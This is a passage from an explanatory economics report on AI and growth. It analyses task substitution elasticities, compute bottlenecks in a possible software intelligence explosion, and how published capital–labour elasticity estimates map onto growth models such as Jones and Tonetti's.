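| 0% | Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Rises slowly towards 19% a year |
| −3% | Machines take over all of them at a definite date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

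In the slow run, nobody could tell from the first 75 years of growth figures which of these paths the economy was on.

If 3% of tasks are permanently left to people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, though a large boom can come first. In the paper's data, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share falls to 3% and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, the paper's formulas imply that income per person rises about 18-fold at σ = 0.3. That rise would take 11 years at 30% growth a year, but it takes far longer in the slow run because machines take over the remaining tasks gradually.

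The 19% long-run growth rate is also surprisingly high for a model described as projecting slow growth. Davidson would not call it explosive, but an economy growing that fast doubles in four years. The run is slow because growth takes a very long time to approach that rate.

### Why σ = 0.3 is so close to the threshold

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between output and ideas in a single number, Φ (capital phi, which is not the φ in the research equation). A 1% rise in output pays for more research, which improves machines and people and leads to more automation. Φ is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises as a result. As with the loop gain described earlier, a value above one leads to an explosion.

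Φ can be estimated from historical data:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

In the slow run, people's productivity grows by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and output grows by 3%, of which one percentage point comes from population growth. In the table, σ varies while those inputs stay fixed. The table covers the middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

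| σ | Φ | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | Growth settles at about 4% a year |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | Growth settles at about 40% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | Infinite income after roughly 170 years |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | Infinite income after roughly 50 years |

Φ passes one at σ = 0.32, just above the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Their exact calculation for the slow run gives a Φ of 0.95 instead of 0.98, so they get long-run growth of 19% instead of 40%. Near the threshold, small differences in Φ greatly change the long-run growth rate. If the automation rate were 1.8% instead of 1.7%, Φ would be above one even at σ = 0.3.

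Even above the threshold, an explosion may be decades away. The times in the table assume initial growth of 2% a year and use a simplified formula from the paper, 1/(g(Φ − 1)), where g is the initial growth rate. For the fast run, where Φ is 2.06 and initial growth is 4.2%, the formula gives 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 because people still have to do the tasks that haven't yet been automated. The times in the table are therefore probably too short.

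Changing σ while holding everything else fixed is also unrealistic. At σ = 0.7, an automation rate of 1.7% would have raised effective labour by 5.7% a year. Effective labour actually grew less than half as fast, so "other" productivity would have to have fallen by more than 3% a year since 1950. If σ is that high, automation has probably been much slower than ChatGPT's estimates imply, and a lower automation rate would bring Φ back down.

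The data restrict Φ more than the table suggests. In the model, effective labour growth is the sum of "other" productivity growth, people's improvement and the effect of automation. The numerator of Φ is the sum of the last two, so it equals effective labour growth minus "other" productivity growth. With effective labour growing by 2.3% a year, Φ exceeds one only if "other" productivity has been falling by more than 0.7% a year. Jones and Tonetti's inputs imply a fall of 0.6%. If "other" productivity had stayed constant, Φ would be about 0.77 and growth would settle at around 3% a year. The case that past trends lead to an eventual explosion therefore depends on a long decline in "other" productivity that nobody has observed directly.

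### The January draft used σ = 0.5

Ten weeks before the March draft, Jones and Tonetti published a version with σ at 0.5, which they described as a common choice in research on tasks. They later lowered it to 0.3, based mainly on measured capital–labour elasticities. The comparison below uses the slow run, the only one in both drafts.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
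| Machines' lead a year | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Income above its initial trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% |
| Long run, if the human share shrinks towards zero | Infinite income | Growth approaches 19% a year |

The long-run result changed completely between the drafts, but the 2060 result differs by only six percentage points. Other inputs also changed, including the initial growth rate, which was 1.4% in the January draft and 2.0% in the March draft. Even so, the comparison suggests that if automation continues at its past pace, whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5 matters little over the next few decades. It would matter a great deal if automation sped up.

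A modest change to research has a much larger effect in the near term. In one version of the January simulation, AI gives research productivity a one-time, permanent boost of 25%. Income in 2040 is then 22% above its initial trend instead of 4%, and growth over those two decades is about one percentage point higher. Jones and Tonetti call the 25% somewhat arbitrary because there is no historical evidence for how large the boost should be.

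### Whether AI would change the model itself

In response to the January draft, Coey argues that a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago and that little in it is specific to AI. He accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts whether relationships estimated from the last several decades will still hold with AI.

One such relationship is the difficulty of finding new ideas. Coey thinks AI could help scientists combine existing knowledge and choose better experiments, which would raise the returns to research. Jones and Tonetti take those returns (λ/φ in the notation used earlier) to be one third. Φ is proportional to them, so an increase from 0.33 to just over 0.35 would push the slow run across the threshold. To match the fast run's Φ of 2.06, the returns would have to more than double, to about 0.72. A small increase in the returns could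 therefore change the eventual outcome, but only a large one would bring an explosion within a few decades.

Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas. A discovery about AI has the same effect as a discovery about concrete, so the model can't represent AI systems improving their own successors. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, software research has its own feedback loop and can speed up before the rest of the economy does. This feedback loop seems to be the most important omission from the fast run. The run assumes a high rate of improvement for all machines but doesn't show where that rate comes from, or whether AI research could push it above the computer industry's historical record.

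Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI, and suggests that they could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. But machines in the model can already replace people within a task, so digital workers would help most if they could do tasks that existing machines can't. In the model, that means a faster rise in the automated share.

Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. He gives no growth forecast of his own, so his objections are reasons to distrust the slow projection rather than evidence for a particular faster one.

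### When the bottleneck is no longer people

Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and thinks this explains almost all of his disagreement with Jones about growth. In his view, software is no longer the main obstacle, and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He believes the model would produce his forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040 with his assumptions.

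That is plausible, at least for the direction of the result, because the slow and fast runs differ greatly even at the same σ. For the same reason, Bayesian Investor is probably wrong that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from σ.

He also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, which is only partly true. If energy becomes the bottleneck and is a poor substitute for everything else, output can't grow much faster than the energy supply, adjusted for efficiency gains. Growth of 30% a year would then require usable energy to grow nearly as fast. But an economy can build more power plants, though not more people, so an energy bottleneck need not hold growth down to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model.

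Bayesian Investor allows that people may keep some work, such as dementia care and sport, but points out that industry can expand without those tasks. However, GDP also includes care and teaching, and when σ is low, spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce. Industrial output could therefore grow by 30% a year while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

Jones cites self-driving cars as an example of how long the last steps can take. They are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. But this is a single example, and most of those years came before the general-purpose learning systems on which Bayesian Investor bases his forecast. If robots can do most physical jobs by the early 2030s, the pace of automation in the slow run will have been too slow, whatever the value of σ.

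## Complementarity between people, AI and computing power in research

Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over research at the same pace as the rest of the economy. In projections of explosive growth, such as Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, AI usually automates research first, especially research on AI itself. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI has automated AI research and hold computing power constant. They conclude that AI progress over the following year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than ten times as fast.

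AI growth projections depend on bottlenecks in research, which may differ from those in production. Research on AI software doesn't require physical or in-person work such as plumbing or childcare, so machines may take it over sooner. But researchers have to test their ideas, and a test can take months in a laboratory or require thousands of chips.

### A model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the CES function to research tasks. (He is not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti.) A laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. In the notation used so far, his formula for the effect of better AI is:

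speed-up of research = [s × (1 − h(1 − f))/f × m^−(1−σ) + h(1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Here f is the share of research tasks that machines do at the start, and s is the machines' share of research spending. When AI advances, machines become m times as productive and people keep a fraction h of their original tasks. As m grows, only the human term, h(1 − s), still limits progress. The exponent is the same as in the earlier formula for displaced workers who move, because the laboratory shifts its budget to the tasks that are still scarce.

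Jones's main example has machines doing half of research tasks for a third of the spending, with σ at 0.5:

| Change in AI | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity at half of the machines' current tasks | 1.44 times |
| Infinite productivity at all of the machines' current tasks | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25 times |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
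| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The top row is included because many research machines are microscopes or particle accelerators, which AI doesn't replace. To speed up progress tenfold, AI has to take over about half of human researchers' tasks, however clever it is. Jones applies this requirement to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

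Machine learning is one field where researchers can begin to estimate the numbers. Jones cites PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in his 2025 paper could do 21% of them. Suppose that all the tasks cost the same, that people once did all of them, and that AI now does 21% for free. Replication would then speed up 1.4-fold at σ = 0.3, 1.6-fold at σ = 0.5 and almost 11-fold at σ = 0.9. Newer systems can presumably do more. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the speed-up would be 27-fold at σ = 0.3 and 100-fold at σ = 0.5.

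Jones expects much smaller gains where experiments make up a large part of the work, as in drug development. The AI system AlphaFold predicts protein structures very accurately, but he argues that this alone hasn't made drug design much faster. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a similar pattern in a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which scientists use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. Even where research speeds up, the economy may gain less, because products that improve quickly still have to be combined with products that improve slowly. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

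Jones takes his σ of 0.5 mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They found complementarity in all the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they examined, with a median σ of about 0.5. But they compared teams with different people, not different machines, so the value may not apply to AI. Jones also draws on Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that a system's speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. He equates the law with σ = 0.5. However, his model lets a laboratory move its budget to the slow parts, and in that case the law corresponds to σ = 0, a much stronger bottleneck.

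### Two elasticities in AI research

The replication example leaves out computer time. Even free AI researchers would have to wait while the models in each paper trained.

AI research therefore involves two elasticities, which are easy to confuse. The σ in Jones's model measures substitution between research tasks, such as choosing a problem, writing code and interpreting a result. The labour–compute elasticity measures how well extra thinking by people or AI can make up for less computing power for experiments.

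Once AI does every research task, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) no longer holds back progress, but a low elasticity between labour and compute still does, because experiments need chips.

Most models cover only part of the complementarity between people, AI and computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, with σ below one, but deliberately leaves out compute for experiments. Its results therefore concern when AI can replace human researchers, not whether compute would then become the constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training new models as separate potential bottlenecks.

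### Estimates from four AI labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the labour–compute elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a percentage equal to the elasticity.

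They ran the calculation in two ways. One measures compute in raw units. The other measures it in experiments close in size to the lab's largest models, on the theory that researchers learn little from much smaller ones. The answers are about as far apart as they could be:

| | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Range across their other checks | 0.89 to 2.77 | −0.77 to 0.13 |
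| Price relative to wages | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Labour's share of spending | Fell | Fell |
| Implied relationship | Strong substitutes | Near-perfect complements |

The same shift in spending produces both answers. Raw compute got cheaper and took a larger share of spending, which happens when the elasticity is above one. But the largest models grew so fast that one frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Experiments took a larger share of spending as their price rose, which happens when the elasticity is below one. (A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

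The two answers have opposite implications for an explosion driven by software alone, with the supply of chips fixed:

- **Above one:** the outcome depends on whether the returns to research, λ/φ, exceed one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, so an explosion looks possible.
- **Exactly one:** λ/φ multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed one. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 apply to labour and compute together, that share would have to be above 83% at the low end or 53% at the high end.
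- **Below one:** fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Software could improve ever faster only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then set off an explosion.

The data are too weak to choose between these cases. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they estimated it as one third of each lab's training compute, a ratio a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments identical for every lab in every year, and they warn that the estimate based on this number could be badly wrong. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

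The estimate for raw compute isn't secure either, because it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes. In practice the difference might not matter for a long time. If labour and compute start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.89 caps the pace of progress at roughly 300 times today's.

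### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Epoch AI had argued in a blog post that a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion early. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, Epoch AI expected any explosion to end before software became ten times as efficient.

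Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) works out what such elasticities imply for a lab that suddenly has unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips. The table shows how many times faster the lab's software could then improve. The middle column gives Davidson's figures, and the others come from the earlier formula for a single wave of automation.

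| Labour–compute elasticity | Labour is 25% of research spending | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 2.1 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.83 | 4.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

Labour's share of spending matters about as much as the elasticity, and Davidson assumes that this share is half. A lab that already spends most of its research budget on chips would have a much lower ceiling.

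Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible. With unlimited cognitive labour, a lab could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of its software. A washing-machine factory can do little of this, so he expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the bottleneck in AI. His view draws on conversations with AI researchers rather than measurements, and he accepts that a sceptic could still defend a low ceiling.

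Davidson also objects that the estimates are extrapolated too far. Economists typically estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would raise it by many powers of ten. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that they are too low. His better argument for a higher value is that the data reflect changes in the number of workers, not in how smart or fast they are. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

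Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms redesign production around whatever has become plentiful, which usually takes years or decades. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise a lab's research in days or weeks. But the lab would presumably have to test its new methods too, and faster thinking won't speed up those tests much if they need a lot of compute.

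The most important disagreement is about whether more efficient algorithms can substitute for more chips. Davidson argues that they can, because researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these because the frontier moves too. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation formalises this reply.

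Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is strong evidence that near-frontier experiments weren't the main constraint in the past, but weaker evidence about the future. Labs may have had capacity for more experiments than their researchers could use well, and a large number of AI researchers would soon use up any such surplus.

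His last objection is that AI can improve by several routes, including better training data and better software around existing models. A CES function with an elasticity below one makes every input essential, but a lab may need only one route that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says the choice within that range makes little difference until AI has multiplied cognitive labour many times over. This holds for a tenfold increase, which speeds up progress 2.8-fold at 0.83 and 3.2-fold at 1. But a thousandfold increase speeds it up 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1, so bottlenecks could matter sooner than he suggests. Even with limited compute, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Limits on how much research can run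 in parallel could also slow an explosion. Trammell (2026) treats these limits as a separate constraint in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

### Evidence from late 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's 2026 safety report on the model of that name). According to the news site Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the model's unusually high score on its capability index to more compute and organisational investment.

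This could reflect a low automated share just as well as strong bottlenecks. Suppose that the other 12% of code changes cost nothing and that coding makes up half of research spending, so AI does 6% of the work for free. Research would then speed up by 9% at σ = 0.3 and 13% at σ = 0.5. A lab could easily miss a speedup of that size, but it would be hard to miss the 86% speedup at σ = 0.9. On these assumptions the report is evidence against a σ close to one, although the share of code changes is a very rough measure of the share of work.

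DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot while progress continues at its old pace. But his remark doesn't include a figure for how much faster research went, so it can't be used to estimate either elasticity.

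Outside the companies, the results are also mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, found no appreciable acceleration in public records of algorithmic optimisation, although AI contributed to two of the records. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents hadn't seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. People working with AI do better on narrower problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants who used Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. These results concern how much research AI can do and how well, rather than σ.

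In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came closer to measuring whether thinking can replace compute. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that compute as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

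This supports Davidson's view that better judgement can reduce the compute needed. The figure of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 gets as much from one hour of computing as an expert gets from 2.3 hours. Even if thinking and compute couldn't substitute for each other at all, such an improvement would raise the limit on progress 2.3-fold. The figure is not an elasticity, which would describe how the trade-off between thinking and compute changes as thinking becomes more plentiful relative to compute.

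One of Jaffe and Sherburn's additional tests is more relevant to that trade-off. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, which raised its efficiency with compute 1.38-fold and its total cost by 53%, though the confidence interval for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain. They also had models predict the results of experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to obtain it. The best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the minimum that random noise allows.

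The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so AI could soon save far more compute if the trend lasts. The quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly a model reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the AI submissions they classified or in the experts' submissions.

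The problems also leave out the large experiments at the centre of the compute dispute, since each problem runs on a single chip and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Whitfill and Wu hope to measure the labour–compute elasticity with randomised trials. Those trials would have to vary cognitive labour and compute separately to settle the dispute, and include experiments large enough to show whether small ones are a good substitute.

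## From measured capital–labour elasticities to task elasticities

Growth models need the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), but no statistical office records an economy's output task by task. Official data cover workers, wages, machines and the cost of using machines. For six decades, economists have used such data to estimate a different quantity, the capital–labour elasticity, which measures how readily firms substitute machines for workers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines and firms respond by using 0.5% more capital per worker, this elasticity is 0.5.

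*GATE* and Jones and Tonetti both use this literature to choose σ, but they interpret it differently. *GATE* treats a published range of 0.45 to 0.87 as a measure of σ and uses about 0.61. Jones and Tonetti argue that capital–labour estimates are an upper limit on σ, and choose 0.3. If infinitely productive machines did 95% of tasks and displaced workers moved freely to the remaining 5%, output could rise about 2,000-fold with a σ of 0.61 and 72-fold with a σ of 0.3.

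### What economists have measured

GATE's range comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which combined 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Elasticities in most industries did not differ significantly from the economy-wide elasticity.

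GATE's default ρ of −0.65 is close to −0.69, the average of the two ends of the range expressed as ρ (−1.22 and −0.15). Averaging ρ instead of σ matters more than this rounding. The midpoint of the range in σ is 0.66, and using it would raise the maximum increase in total labour in GATE from about 1,100-fold to 3,500-fold if automation stopped at 95% of tasks.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) found lower values in a larger review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. They collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies covering many countries. The average was 0.9 when each study counted equally. They concluded that this was much too high, mainly because of publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more often than others.

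The bias arises because a negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one usually try another method. Noisy data also produce estimates that are far too high, but these aren't obviously wrong, so discarding only the negative ones raises the average. Gechert and colleagues found that positive estimates were six times as likely to appear in print as negative ones, and that less precise estimates tended to be larger. Their main corrections lower the average to about 0.5, and the full set of alternatives ranges from 0.28 to 0.61. They write that nobody had addressed this bias before, so GATE's range probably still contains some of it.

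The figure of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti cite depends on two further judgements. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, because countries differ in many ways that affect both wages and productivity, and they prefer methods that use the cost of capital to those that use only wages. With these choices, their best-practice estimate is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. With country comparisons it would be 0.50. They call 0.3 their best guess and warn that it won't suit every use.

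Both reviews find an elasticity below one, but they differ on why estimates vary. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how researchers model technological change, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that those assumptions have little systematic effect.

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Oberfield and Raval used census data on individual US factories to compare capital per worker in high-wage and low-wage areas. New technology can raise local wages, so they relied on wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They estimated an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 paper by Alwyn Young, who estimated about 0.4 to 0.5 from US data.

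### How the capital–labour elasticity depends on σ

Suppose all tasks are about equally large and machines do a fraction f of them. When the cost of using machines, r, rises by 1%, each automated task gets σ% less capital. When the wage, w, rises by 1%, each human task gets σ% less labour. (These are responses to relative prices, with total output held fixed.) Multiplying by the number of tasks in each group gives the economy's capital per worker:

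K/L = constant × f/(1 − f) × (w/r)^σ

The constant depends on how productive machines and people are. If f stays fixed, a 1% rise in relative wages raises capital per worker by σ%, so the capital–labour elasticity equals σ. Jones and Tonetti prove that this also holds when tasks differ in importance and in how well people and machines do them.

But higher wages also make it worthwhile to use machines for more tasks. The automated share then rises, which adds a second term:

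capital–labour elasticity = σ + (% rise in f/(1 − f) for each 1% rise in w/r)

The second term can't be negative in this model, because higher relative wages never make firms move tasks from capital back to labour. A measured capital–labour elasticity is therefore an upper limit on σ.

A small amount of automation can make the measured elasticity much larger than the task elasticity. Suppose σ is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. With no new automation, capital per worker rises by 2.9%. If firms also automate slightly more tasks, so that f goes from 50% to 50.7%, capital per worker rises by 5.9%. An economist who observed only wages, capital and labour would report an elasticity of 0.6. If machines already did 81% of tasks, the figure Jones and Tonetti use for 2023, the same effect would take an increase of only 0.4 percentage points,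 which is too small for anyone to measure.

The table shows the σ implied by several measured capital–labour elasticities, assuming that half of all tasks are automated at the start, as before, and that firms automate slightly more when relative wages rise by 10%.

| Measured capital–labour elasticity | σ if no new tasks are automated | σ if f rises by 0.5 points | σ if f rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
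| 0.3 (Gechert and colleagues, best practice) | 0.30 | 0.09 | Impossible |
| 0.5 (Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias only) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 (middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for manufacturing) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 0.87 (top of Knoblach and colleagues' range) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Jones and Tonetti's argument for an upper limit on σ is sound within their model, but it doesn't establish that σ is 0.3. If the true capital–labour elasticity is 0.3 and firms automate at all in response to wages, σ must be lower than 0.3. If it is 0.6, σ could be 0.3 or 0.5.

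### Automation that looks like worsening machines

The automated share has not stayed fixed over the long run. A standard CES function of capital and labour has one productivity term for each. When Jones and Tonetti fit this function to data on US private business from 1950 to 2023, labour's term grows by 2.3% a year and capital's falls by 1.0% a year. Taken literally, the fall in capital's term means that machines became less productive over the period.

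Automation is a more sensible explanation, because it spreads capital over more tasks and leaves less for each automated one. In a production function without tasks, this appears as falling productivity. Young found the same pattern before Jones and Tonetti.

Automation pushes the measured elasticity above σ only when firms automate because wages have risen. If better machines would have taken over a task at any plausible wage, the change counts as part of the trend in technology. But wages and technology rise together over time, and Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their prices over time can't identify both the elasticity and the direction of technological change. Researchers therefore have to assume something about technology, or find wage differences that technology didn't cause. Oberfield and Raval use such differences, which makes their estimates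 more credible as capital–labour elasticities. However, the factories they study could still respond to high local wages by automating tasks, so the estimates are only an upper limit on σ.

### Choosing a time horizon

In the growth models, σ describes an economy that can freely change how much capital or labour each task gets while the list of automated tasks stays the same. No period of real data fits that description well. Over a few months, firms automate few new tasks, but they also have little room to change how much capital each task gets. Gechert and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity of −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over ten years, firms can replace their machines, but they can also automate more tasks.

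Over still longer periods, high wages may also change technology by encouraging companies to invent labour-saving machines. Oberfield and Raval show that allowing for this moves their baseline elasticity estimate towards one. The capital–labour elasticity could therefore be close to one over half a century even if σ is very low.

The right horizon for estimating σ depends on what else the model includes. Both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model track automation separately, so their σ should exclude it. Using a long-run estimate counts some automation twice, once in σ and again in the automated share. If the true σ is 0.3 and a modeller uses a measured 0.6, the model's maximum increase in output from automating 95% of tasks goes from 72-fold to about 1,800-fold.

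A long-run estimate suits a model that has only capital and labour and doesn't track tasks. It is also closer to what Davidson's 2023 model needs for its elasticity between cognitive work and capital. His guesses imply an elasticity of 0.66 for the production of goods, which happens to be the midpoint of Knoblach and colleagues' range. The two elasticities still don't cover exactly the same work, because capital–labour studies include manual workers.

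### From one factory to the whole economy

The elasticity for manufacturing is higher than the elasticity for a typical factory because customers can also substitute. When wages rise, products that take a lot of labour become more expensive, and buyers switch to products made mostly by machines. The sector then uses more capital per worker even if no factory changes its methods. In Oberfield and Raval's simplest model:

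sector elasticity = (1 − χ) × factory elasticity + χ × elasticity of demand

The weight χ (chi) measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital. It is zero if they all use the same mix of capital and labour, and one if each uses only capital or only labour. For instance, with a factory elasticity of 0.4, a demand elasticity of 3 and a χ of 0.08, the sector's elasticity is 0.61. In the paper's actual estimates, switching between factories accounts for about a third of all substitution.

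A model of the whole economy should count such switching, because it lets the economy get by with less of a scarce task. GATE models world output, so a factory-level estimate would omit this switching. Jones and Tonetti apply the same σ to private business as a whole and to single industries such as car making, although the right values could differ.

Moving from manufacturing to the whole economy won't necessarily raise the elasticity further. Buyers may switch easily between two brands of furniture, but not between furniture and nursing care. If buyers substitute between the products of different industries less readily than producers within an industry substitute between capital and labour, the formula gives a lower elasticity for the economy than for the average industry.

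For the same reason, a bottleneck in one workplace is weak evidence about σ for an economy. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of one even if each of its factories must use capital and labour in fixed proportions. A factory that can't run without its operators has an elasticity near zero, but its customers may be able to buy from a factory that needs fewer operators.

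### Barnett's estimate from remote work

Capital–labour studies measure substitution between the tasks that machines do now and the tasks that people do now. AI would divide the human tasks into those it takes over and those it doesn't. If a single σ holds for every pair of tasks, the old estimates still apply. But lorry driving may be a much better or worse substitute for accounting than past machine work was for past human work.

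Matthew Barnett tried to estimate the new division directly in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. He assumed that AI would mainly automate work that people can do remotely, and had GPT-4o classify tasks as remote or on-site. It classified about 34% as remote. He then fitted a CES function to US data from 2008 onwards, with remote and on-site work as the two inputs.

The fitted elasticity was about 12, and Barnett used 10 as his optimistic value. At that value, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about 300-fold. At his pessimistic value of 0.5, output rises only 1.5- to 3-fold, depending on how many displaced workers move to on-site jobs.

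Most of the variation behind the high estimate came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of the workforce went online. Output held up fairly well, so remote work seemed to be a good substitute for on-site work. But a lawyer who reviews contracts at home instead of in an office is still doing the same task, so the pandemic provides almost no evidence about whether extra contract reviews could make up for a shortage of builders.

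The pandemic data probably bias the estimate upwards for two other reasons. Employers switched the jobs best suited to remote work, so the data provide little evidence about the rest, and government spending supported output at the same time. The pessimistic value is also poorly supported. It comes from a study of inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed rather than measured how easily people substitute between food and other goods.

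### How a high elasticity can hide an essential task

Even a perfectly measured elasticity between remote and on-site work could mislead, because it describes only small changes from today's mix. An economy can substitute one kind of work for the other easily at first and then run into a bottleneck.

Suppose an economy has one unit of remote work and one unit of on-site work, and produces two services. Each unit of the online service takes 0.9 units of remote work and 0.1 units of on-site work, such as maintaining the servers. Each unit of the in-person service takes 0.1 units of remote work and 0.9 units of on-site work. Within a service, one kind of work can't replace the other at all, but customers are equally happy with either service. The economy starts by producing one unit of each, so total output is 2.

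Now AI adds a second unit of remote work. On-site workers move from the in-person service to the online one, where each supports much more output, and total output rises to 3. Each further unit of remote work adds one unit of output. An economist with data from this period would conclude that remote and on-site work are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity.

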